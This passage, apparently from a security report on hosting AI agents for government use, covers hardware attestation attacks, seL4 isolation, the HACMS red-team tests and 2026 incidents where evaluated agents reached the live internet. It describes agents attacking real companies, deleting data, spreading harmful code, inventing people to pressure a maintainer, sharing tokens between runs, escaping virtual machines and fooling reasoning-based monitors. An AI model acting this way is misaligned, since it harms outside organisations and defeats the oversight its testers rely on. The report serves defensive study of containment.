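The forgery can also undermine trust in an attached GPU. Without breaking Nvidia's chip, Chuang and colleagues passed the Nvidia check using an attestation from a different computer, while running a language-model application with no TEE protection. A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but the customer relies on software in the processor's TEE to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same machine. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can replace that software with their own.

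Even when no key has been stolen, attestation is poor evidence of where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarised a study of encrypted connections that include an attestation, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The study tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately with AI.

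Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that TEE users have begun to adopt. The first is to verify that the hardware sits in a secure cloud data centre. The second, which is stricter, is to release secrets only to processors on a list of individual units known to be in safe places. An agency that owns its servers can draw up such a list fairly easily, but the safeguard fails if somebody extracted a listed processor's key before the server arrived.

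### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such attacks are outside its threat model, which states which attackers a product should resist.

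There is also a practical reason. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, a patch to the processor's internal instructions, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. AMD has been more flexible when a patch could help. In December 2025 it fixed another flaw, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, as an extra layer of defence, even though the flaw requires physical access and lies outside the threat model.

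The exclusion was public before the attacks, but buyers could easily have missed it. Vendors advertise TEEs as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats one company's claim, false for these processors, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

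In a guarded government data centre, the vendors' position is mostly reasonable. Locked racks and cleared staff keep outsiders away from the hardware. An air gap also stops someone who forges attestations elsewhere, because they cannot connect to a key service on a classified network. The remaining danger is a disloyal technician who has administrator rights or works with an administrator. The agency can make such an attack harder by giving the technician and administrator jobs to different people, requiring two people to be present when a server is opened, and inspecting memory modules on delivery. These measures cost little compared with the data centre, but they again require the agency to trust its operator, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

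An enemy may capture a server in the field, such as one at a forward base or on a ship, and then have unlimited time to attack it. The vendors' threat model excludes this attacker, the one the server's owner has most reason to fear. The TEE still helps against someone who breaks in over a network, but the owner should assume that whoever captures the machine can eventually forge its attestations and, if it is still running, read what it was processing. The key service must therefore remove a lost machine from its list immediately. OpenAI's commitment to supply its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud avoids much of this problem.

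A contractor's building is somewhere between the two. It may have good locks, but cleaners, landlords and maintenance firms enter regularly, often at night. If nobody can say who has been alone with a server, its attestation deserves little weight.

### A faster interposer

Of the 2025 interposer attacks, Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, and TEE.fail needed bulky instruments and a slowed-down memory bus, which somebody might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these limitations. Its interposer costs $159 in parts, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, the attacker works entirely through software.

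DDRop drops selected writes to memory, so the old encrypted data stays in place. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor accepts it as current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copy its memory unencrypted and restore the original data afterwards. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurements of a trusted one, and the processor signed a valid report for it. An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks would block the first attack but not the second.

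They list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government as ways to get at the hardware. Compelled access should concern any agency that rents servers abroad, because the host country's authorities could order the data centre to let them in.

### Flaws that need no physical access

Several attacks published in 2026 use only software. The vendors cannot call these out of scope, because TEEs are designed to resist a hostile host.

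StackWarp, disclosed in January, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Someone who controls the host can alter a protected machine's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its working data, and so run their own code inside the machine. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) warn in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, is on. Turning it off reduces the server's capacity.

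An attack on Intel TDX is more directly relevant to language models. *TDXRay* (2026) shows how a host can record which small blocks of memory a protected virtual machine touches, without decrypting any of them, and recover users' prompts from the pattern. Intel replied in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance for software inside the TEE, which means writing the program so that the memory it touches does not depend on the text it is reading. An agency cannot assume that ordinary software for running models is written this way, and attestation will not reveal the weakness.

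In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how an attacker who has broken into a server remotely could extract the seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The consequence is much the same as that of TEE.fail. A patch may prevent further thefts, but it cannot make a copied seed secret again.

Mior and Skyfall followed in November, both from teams that included researchers at ETH Zurich. During start-up, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory, and Mior diverts some of these entries to a graphics card the attacker controls. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table stays unprotected. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. The attacker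 needs control of the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card, which any GPU server already contains. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor. It reads data left behind in the processor's cache, and it recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that AMD had dated its first fixes for both attacks 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server makers must then adapt the firmware and pass it on. Intel released fixes for its TDX software in February and August and rated both sets of flaws high severity.

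Classified networks will get these updates even later, because staff have to carry them across the air gap. Until then, a key service's rule against old firmware will not stop someone who can forge reports.

An AI agent cannot physically install an interposer, but it could use a software attack. It would first have to break out of its own virtual machine and take over the host, which is a serious obstacle. If it succeeded, it could try these techniques on every other protected virtual machine on that server, and the published research would help it. Agencies should therefore avoid hosting a TEE that holds unrelated secrets on the same server as an agent that can run code.

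### RAND's five levels

The RAND guidelines that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consulted for their design date from 2024 and concern the theft of model weights. They define five security levels by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort;
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations;
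- SL5: the same organisations' top-priority operations.

The memory-bus attacks are hard to place on RAND's scale of security levels because an amateur could afford the equipment, but getting it into a guarded rack takes an insider. SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND expects a system to withstand insiders, so from that level up, a TEE built on current processors needs physical security around it.

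RAND recommends that developers use TEEs, keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people reach them, and run programmes to detect disloyal staff. For SL5 it adds completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave, and it judged that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level. Classified data centres already have many of these protections, so a TEE there adds another layer. In a contractor's server room with few of them, the TEE would have to stop a state's agents largely by itself, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that it cannot.

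## The seL4 kernel and DARPA's unmanned helicopter

A TEE protects an agent from the machine it runs on. An agency also needs to stop an agent that can run code from taking over the machine. This is the job of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the hardware and decides what every other program can access. An attacker who exploits the right flaw in the kernel gets the same control.

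seL4 is a kernel small enough that its developers could prove mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. They completed the first version of the proof in 2009. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, describes the design, which came from his research group in Sydney. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers full control of one part of the aircraft's software. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, who managed the work for DARPA, reported what happened.

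In 2007 the NSA published a protection profile for separation kernels, which is a list of security requirements for that type of product. It withdrew the profile in 2011 because meeting the requirements did not show that the larger system around a kernel would protect national security information. The same caution applies to seL4, even though the evidence for it is much stronger.

### Tokens instead of user accounts

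On Linux, a program normally inherits the permissions of the user who starts it. If the logistics officer can open ten thousand files, so can any script the agent runs under the officer's account. seL4 uses capabilities, which the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* defines as unforgeable tokens that represent privileges. Each capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, and states what its holder may do with it. A request works like this:

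1. The kernel keeps a table of each program's capabilities in memory that the program cannot touch.
2. The program asks for an operation by giving a position in its table, for example "write to whatever is in slot 7".
3. The kernel looks in slot 7. If the capability there permits writing, the kernel carries out the request, and otherwise it returns an error.

A program cannot forge a capability because it handles only slot numbers. If its table has no capability for the officer's personnel file, the program cannot even request the file.

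When the machine starts, the kernel gives one initial program capabilities for the free memory and the devices. That program creates all the others and distributes the capabilities among them. To build separate partitions, it gives each one its own memory and creates channels only between partitions that need to communicate. The processor then blocks any attempt by a partition to read or write memory outside its share.

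A partition can hold a virtual machine running a complete Linux system. In Heiser's example, an application that needs the network communicates with a small program that handles network protocols, and that program communicates with a Linux virtual machine containing the network card's driver. The application has no capability for a channel to the driver, so it cannot bypass the protocol program.

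The same layout would suit the officer's agent. The agent and its scripts would run in one Linux virtual machine, the network driver would run in another, and a gateway program between them would check every message. Even if the agent gained administrator rights over its own Linux system, its scripts and tool requests could still reach the network only through the gateway.

### What the developers proved

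The specification describes mathematically what each operation of the kernel should do. The first proof, called functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification does not allow. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group's research site, explains that a later proof extends this to the binary, the machine code that the processor actually runs. Nobody therefore has to trust the compiler that translated one into the other. In outline:

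behaviours of the binary ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

This rules out whole classes of common errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers often use to take over a program. It would be worth little if the specification itself permitted leaks, so further proofs establish two security properties:

- Integrity means that a program can change only the data it has authority to change.
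- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn information without authority. Imagine two runs of the machine that differ only in the data held by a secret partition. A partition with no channel from the secret one must observe exactly the same things in both runs.

Both properties depend on a correct configuration. If an engineer mistakenly gives the agent and the network driver a shared block of memory, the kernel will let them use it to bypass the gateway.

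The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues put the proof of correctness at about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and developing the tools and methods for the proof took another nine. The kernel is modestly slower than an older, unverified one of the same family, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 to send a message from one program to another.

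The proofs also need maintenance, because a change to a few lines of code can invalidate them. The developers accept a change to the main version of the kernel only if the proofs still hold or somebody repairs them. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) described the seL4 proof as the only one of its size that anyone had kept current while the software evolved. The full collection of proofs has since passed a million lines.

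A buyer has to check which proofs cover the processor and settings in question. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, with support from Britain's NCSC. The functional correctness proof for those processors dated from 2024. A newer version of the kernel, for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks, had a correctness proof only for RISC-V, a different family of processors. Proofcraft was still extending the proofs to machines with several processor cores, where each core runs a separate copy of seL4. This matters for agents because servers usually have dozens of cores.

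### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of what the proofs take for granted, so that reviewers know where to look for trouble.

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its manual describes | A design flaw in the processor, or somebody tampering with the memory |
| The start-up code is correct | The kernel begins in a state that the proofs do not cover |
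| Short pieces of assembly code, and the kernel's direct operations on the hardware, are correct | An error in handling the processor's caches or memory tables |
| Devices do not write to memory they have no right to | A network or graphics card overwrites the kernel |

The last assumption concerns direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor or the kernel's checks. An engineer can switch DMA off, trust the device and its driver, or use an IOMMU, a hardware filter that restricts each device to the memory assigned to it. The IOMMU then becomes part of the hardware that must work correctly.

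The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. Partitions on the same processor share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A program in one partition can fill the cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long that data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache another partition has used. Two cooperating programs can use this as a covert channel.

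Heiser and other researchers developed a remedy called time protection. The kernel gives each partition its own portion of the large shared cache and clears the smaller caches every time it switches partitions. Clearing takes longer when there is more data to write back, so the duration of the switch could itself carry a message. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition. The method needs a processor that can clear all of its hidden state, and many processors cannot.

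Fixed time slots also prevent partitions from signalling through how long they occupy the processor. Until 2026, the proof of information flow required a single timetable that was built into the kernel and could not change while the system ran. A new interface that Proofcraft delivered in June lets the system switch between prepared timetables, for example with long slots while virtual machines start up and short ones afterwards. Fixed slots still suit an agent badly because its work comes in bursts between long waits for the model. If four partitions have equal slots, the agent gets a quarter of the processor even when the other three are idle.

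### Six weeks inside the aircraft

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to show that software built with proofs could resist skilled attackers when running on real vehicles. Its air team worked on a small quadcopter, whose software was open to every researcher in the programme, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots but able to fly without them. The programme assumed that attackers knew the whole design, including all the source code, but had no physical access. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

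At the start, a red team of professional penetration testers had six weeks to attack the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. The developers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had six more weeks to attack the new version and could not break in.

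The next phase introduced seL4, along with an untrustworthy neighbour. Few organisations can replace all the software on an aircraft, so the developers deliberately included some that nobody had verified. The design had two computers. One kept the aircraft stable and flying. The other, the mission computer, handled messages from the ground and directed the flight plan, and it ran seL4 with two partitions:

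- The first held the verified, security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station.
- The second held Linux and a camera application, with access to the drivers for the camera and the WiFi hardware.

Boeing's engineers configured the helicopter in a similar way. The safety pilot on its test flight noticed no difference in how it handled.

This time the red team received the source code and administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run any code they chose there. In six weeks, they failed to break into the vehicles from outside, escape from the Linux partition or disrupt the operation of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

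Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an attack on a quadcopter running conventional software without the partition. The testers got in through the video camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the quadcopter's radio link and flew it back to their own base. The version with HACMS software also withstood hackers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

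HACMS is unusually good evidence about confining an agent because the red team started with complete control of its own Linux system, which is the position a hostile agent that can run code would hope to reach. The Anderson panel's objection to break-in tests has less force here because the proofs already covered the kernel, and the attack mainly tested what the proofs left out, such as the configuration. But the team was trying to break out or disrupt the flight, so its failure is weak evidence about whether one partition could secretly leak information to another, which is the main worry on a classified network.

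In the final phase, the developers added a geofence, a verified program that stops the aircraft from leaving a set area whatever the rest of the software does. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave that area. A guardrail on an AI agent has a similar role, but "stay inside these coordinates" is much easier to specify precisely than "do not reveal anything secret".

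### Containers, virtual machines and seL4

Most developers today would run the agent's scripts in a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container have their own view of the files and the network, but all containers on the machine share one Linux kernel. A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel and a few simulated devices. It usually still runs on top of a Linux system, but the agent can reach much less of that system directly than it could from a container.

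| Where the agent's code runs | What must work to contain it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared Linux kernel, about 20 million lines | Testing and patching |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The virtual machine software, and usually a Linux kernel beneath it | Testing and patching, with fewer routes to attack |
| Partition on seL4 | About 10,000 lines of kernel, the configuration, the start-up code and any device that can write to memory | Proofs for the kernel and the HACMS tests |

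Size matters because larger programs have more flaws, and Heiser estimates that the Linux kernel contains tens of thousands of bugs. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues examined Linux compromises rated critical and concluded that a design like seL4's would have prevented 29% of them completely and reduced another 55% to below critical severity. Heiser has an obvious interest in the comparison, and even by his figures about one in six would have stayed critical.

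Recent tests make the first two rows look weaker. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 separate flaws through which a program could take over a Linux system, at roughly $1,280 each. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked an OpenAI model to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used for containment, and it escaped three times. Hempel and colleagues' confinement guarantee depends on the agent being unable to escape its virtual machine, so a result like this undermines the guarantee for the most capable agents.

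Running the agent's virtual machine on seL4 would add a second barrier. Each virtual machine on seL4 has its own copy of the software that simulates its devices, and that copy runs without special privileges. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine would control only that copy, and would still have to defeat seL4 to reach another partition.

### Why an agent is harder to host than a flight computer

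The tools for building on seL4 suit systems like a flight computer, which runs a fixed set of programs and accepts a short list of messages. Microkit, the recommended tool, requires the engineer to decide in advance which modules exist and which of them may communicate. The kernel provides no file system or networking, and Heiser compares it to assembly language because building anything complicated directly on it takes a lot of work.

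An agent's needs are much less predictable. Dinaburg describes a common case where the agent must download, build and debug software, do research, and set up services in different configurations. Nobody can list every program this requires in advance, so the agent would have to work inside one large Linux partition. Ordinary Linux permissions apply there, and a compromised tool could read the agent's notes or steal its credentials. Engineers could give the riskiest tools their own partitions, but they would have to design an interface for each one.

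Another problem is that the model runs on accelerators, usually GPUs. Their drivers are very large, and much of their firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot examine it or prove anything about it. An engineer can put the driver in its own partition, which keeps its bugs out of the kernel, but the driver still handles every prompt. The GPU also transfers data by DMA, so the isolation depends on the IOMMU being correct and properly configured.

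Running the model on a separate machine would be simpler. The agent's runtime and scripts could then run on a computer with seL4 and no GPU, and send text to the model through the gateway. The proofs would not cover the model's machine, but the agent's scripts would have no direct access to it.

HACMS also had the advantage that it could tolerate losing the camera application. But the officer's agent is useful only because it can read the orders database and write to suppliers. If an attacker takes over the agent with an injected instruction, seL4 will protect the other partitions, but the attacker will control the orders because the agent's job requires capabilities for them.

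### AI-written proofs

Proofs have remained rare because few projects could justify 11 person-years of work for 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues advised developers against verifying existing software. Writing the code and the proof together was easier, because nobody had to work out from old code what it was supposed to do.

AI has made that advice look dated. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a few weeks' work with a company called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. The project started from existing tests that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a statement about every possible input. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them.

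EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, and show that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on RISC-V processors, and to programs that do one thing at a time. They also rely on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Claude patched bugs in some libraries during the work and failed to prove some other targets.

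That is a weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved. A library that never crashes can still give a wrong answer, whereas functional correctness covers everything the kernel does. The amounts of work are therefore not directly comparable, although checking more than a hundred libraries in weeks of machine work would not have been possible before.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, went further. It proved that the messaging app Signal's unmodified machine code has the main security properties its protocol is meant to provide, such as keeping old messages secret if someone later steals a key. The team's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the security properties and how the processor behaves.

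Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small checking program rejects any invalid step and makes the AI try again. Approving the specification is harder. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and modeling the system, because a checked proof covers only the specification and system model that somebody chose.

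An earlier experiment shows how this can fail. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program together with proofs about it, as kirancodes.me recounts. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a tester then ran the program 105 million times with Claude's help and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The tester did find two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the supporting software that runs the program. Researchers who tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, found similar bugs in 2011, in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware.

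Making proofs easier to write will not make Linux trustworthy soon. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, Linux's 20 million lines would need about 960 million lines of proof, nearly 150 times what DeepMind's agents wrote for Signal. Somebody would also have to specify what all of Linux should do and keep that specification up to date. Programs that run on Linux are a more realistic target. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything one small Linux program does on x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model.

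DARPA still funds this kind of work. According to Proofcraft, DARPA's PROVERS programme is funding work to port the newer seL4 proofs to 64-bit Arm. DARPA is also working with the Air Force to bring mathematical verification into the programme for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Like HACMS, both efforts concentrate on vehicles and embedded computers, where the software changes slowly.

For agents, the gateway is probably the best component to verify formally. It is small, it is on the only path out, and an agency could specify some of its rules exactly. For example, a proof could show that, whatever the agent sends, the gateway releases only order forms with a listed part number, a quantity below 100 and an approved supplier's address.

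## Sealed test environments that reached the internet in 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking skills before release to decide which safeguards it needs. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, an agent must find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Testers switch off the filters that would stop a released model from carrying out attacks, so they can see everything the model can do. The isolation of the test environment then has to protect everyone outside it.

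In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all reported that agents under test had acted against real organisations on the internet. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that everyone believed was off, whereas AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for its agents.

### An open route that nobody had checked

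Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents that occurred across six runs. All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a security company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

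The simulated network was supposed to have no route to the internet, but a configuration mistake left one open. Neither company knew about the route, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access but didn't say which systems it must leave alone. When Claude came across real companies' systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. In one incident, it downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. In another, it put harmful code online, which ran on 15 outside systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

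Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The sentence in the prompt added no protection because it only described that configuration, and did so incorrectly. It may have made things worse by giving Claude a reason to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network turns out to be open.

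The July search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest incident known until then was from April. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious, which left the total at four incidents in seven runs.

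Before this, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the runs had ended. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the records and recognise every bad run they see, their chance of finding at least one of seven is:

1 − (1 − f)⁷

A random 10% sample of runs has a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 1% sample has about a 7% chance. Even a sample that included one would have come too late for the organisations affected. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there would have been plenty of time to act on an alarm raised during the run.

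OpenAI's models had also got out of Irregular's environment. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular about Anthropic's own incidents. Each developer described a test in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website and the model attacked the real one. Irregular's mistake affected both customers, and neither had found it by testing the environment.

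### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

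In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out, so the isolation protected the institute. AISI had built no comparable protection for outsiders. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI wrote that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for.

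Some prompts also contained an error that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by the intended route. This probably encouraged agents to look for other routes, though AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the prompt was correct.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and about an hour after the alert AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

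### Detection times compared

| | Anthropic's models at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by design, on by mistake | On by design |
| Earliest known activity | April 2026, later corrected to January | 25 July 2026 |
| Noticed | 23–24 July; the January incident not before August | 28 July |
| Time unnoticed | About three months; more than six for the January incident | About three days |
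| What revealed it | A search of old records | An alert about outgoing data |
| Time to stop the tests | The same day | About an hour |

AISI took about three days to detect the problem and an hour to respond. Anthropic also responded quickly once it had seen the evidence, stopping all its cyber tests on the day the review began. The two differed much more in how long they took to look. AISI had a monitor running continuously, while Anthropic reviewed its records only because another company had reported trouble.

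AISI was partly lucky, because the monitor reacted to Tor, which few legitimate programs use. It was a general monitor for the institute's systems and was not built for the evaluation. Ordinary web traffic from a machine allowed to browse the web would have looked normal, as the agents' earlier activity apparently did.

Removing harmful code within an hour can also be too slow. In Anthropic's incident, the code was online for about an hour before the site's own security systems removed it, and in that time it reached all 15 systems. Anthropic therefore now uses a classifier meant to block an attempt to leave the environment before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

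### Testing the exit before each run

The mistake at Irregular would have been easy to find with an egress test, which checks whether anything inside an environment can reach the outside. A simple one works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, a script runs on every machine that the agent will be able to use, including the simulated targets.
2. The script tries to contact a server on the internet that the testers control, by each kind of connection the machine supports.
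3. Every attempt should fail. If one succeeds, the run does not start.
4. The same script runs on a machine known to be online, where it should succeed. Otherwise the failures in step 3 may only mean that the script is broken.

The targets matter because an agent that takes over one can use its connections. Testers need to repeat the check for every run because they often rebuild the environment between runs and can make a mistake each time. The check takes minutes, which is short compared with a run of ten hours or more.

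A script finds only the routes its author thought to try, the same limit Lampson saw in lists of leaks. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to let the model look for a way out first, under close supervision, with no internet connection and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. This search will find more routes than a fixed script, though the Anderson panel's objection to break-in tests still applies.

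An egress test would not have helped AISI, which already knew that the connection was open. The remedy in that case is to restrict access, either by limiting the agent's connection to a short list of addresses for downloading tools or by copying the tools in beforehand. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

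### Shared services as a way out

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models left a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. This incident prompted Anthropic's search.

Few test environments are completely cut off. The machines inside may need to fetch software packages, store logs or send text to a model that runs elsewhere, and an organisation usually provides one service for each job and shares it across many environments. If a service can also reach the internet, the isolation of every environment that uses it depends on that service's security. An ordinary egress test may miss this because the machines have no direct route to the internet, and can reach it only if somebody takes control of the service or tricks it into forwarding a request.

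Engineers therefore have to treat every service that an agent can contact as part of the boundary. They need to know what else each service can connect to, who keeps it patched, and what an agent could do after taking it over. Having fewer services makes this easier. Anthropic now wants cyber tests to have one outside connection by default, to the model itself, with the access keys for that connection stored outside the environment. It has also retired some shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. OpenAI went further and moved its training and evaluation of frontier models into offline environments, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

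AISI's incident shows that a shared service can also connect environments that are supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Each run had its own virtual machine, and Lampson's rule that a confined program must remember nothing between uses seemed to hold. The agents got around it because they could all read from and write to the same website.

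An agency could make this mistake without any internet connection. If two agents work in separate compartments of a secret network but can both write to the same wiki or code library, either can leave data or instructions there for the other.

### Monitoring that does not depend on the agent

At first, Anthropic considered its incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company still thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Its later experiments tested whether the agent itself could serve as a second safeguard by noticing the open route and stopping.

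Models did not reliably stop attacking when they recognised that a target was real. One unreleased model did stop, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet.

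Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's description of its environment can therefore be misled if the description is mistaken or dishonest.

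A network monitor avoids this problem because it records connections regardless of what the agent believes about them. Like a guardrail, it belongs on a machine the agent cannot reach. Its rule can be very simple in a sealed environment where the only permitted connection is to the model, because any attempt to contact another address should end the run. AISI's monitor had a much harder task because it had to pick out suspicious traffic from traffic AISI had allowed.

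AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to give agents credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

### Anthropic suspends live web access

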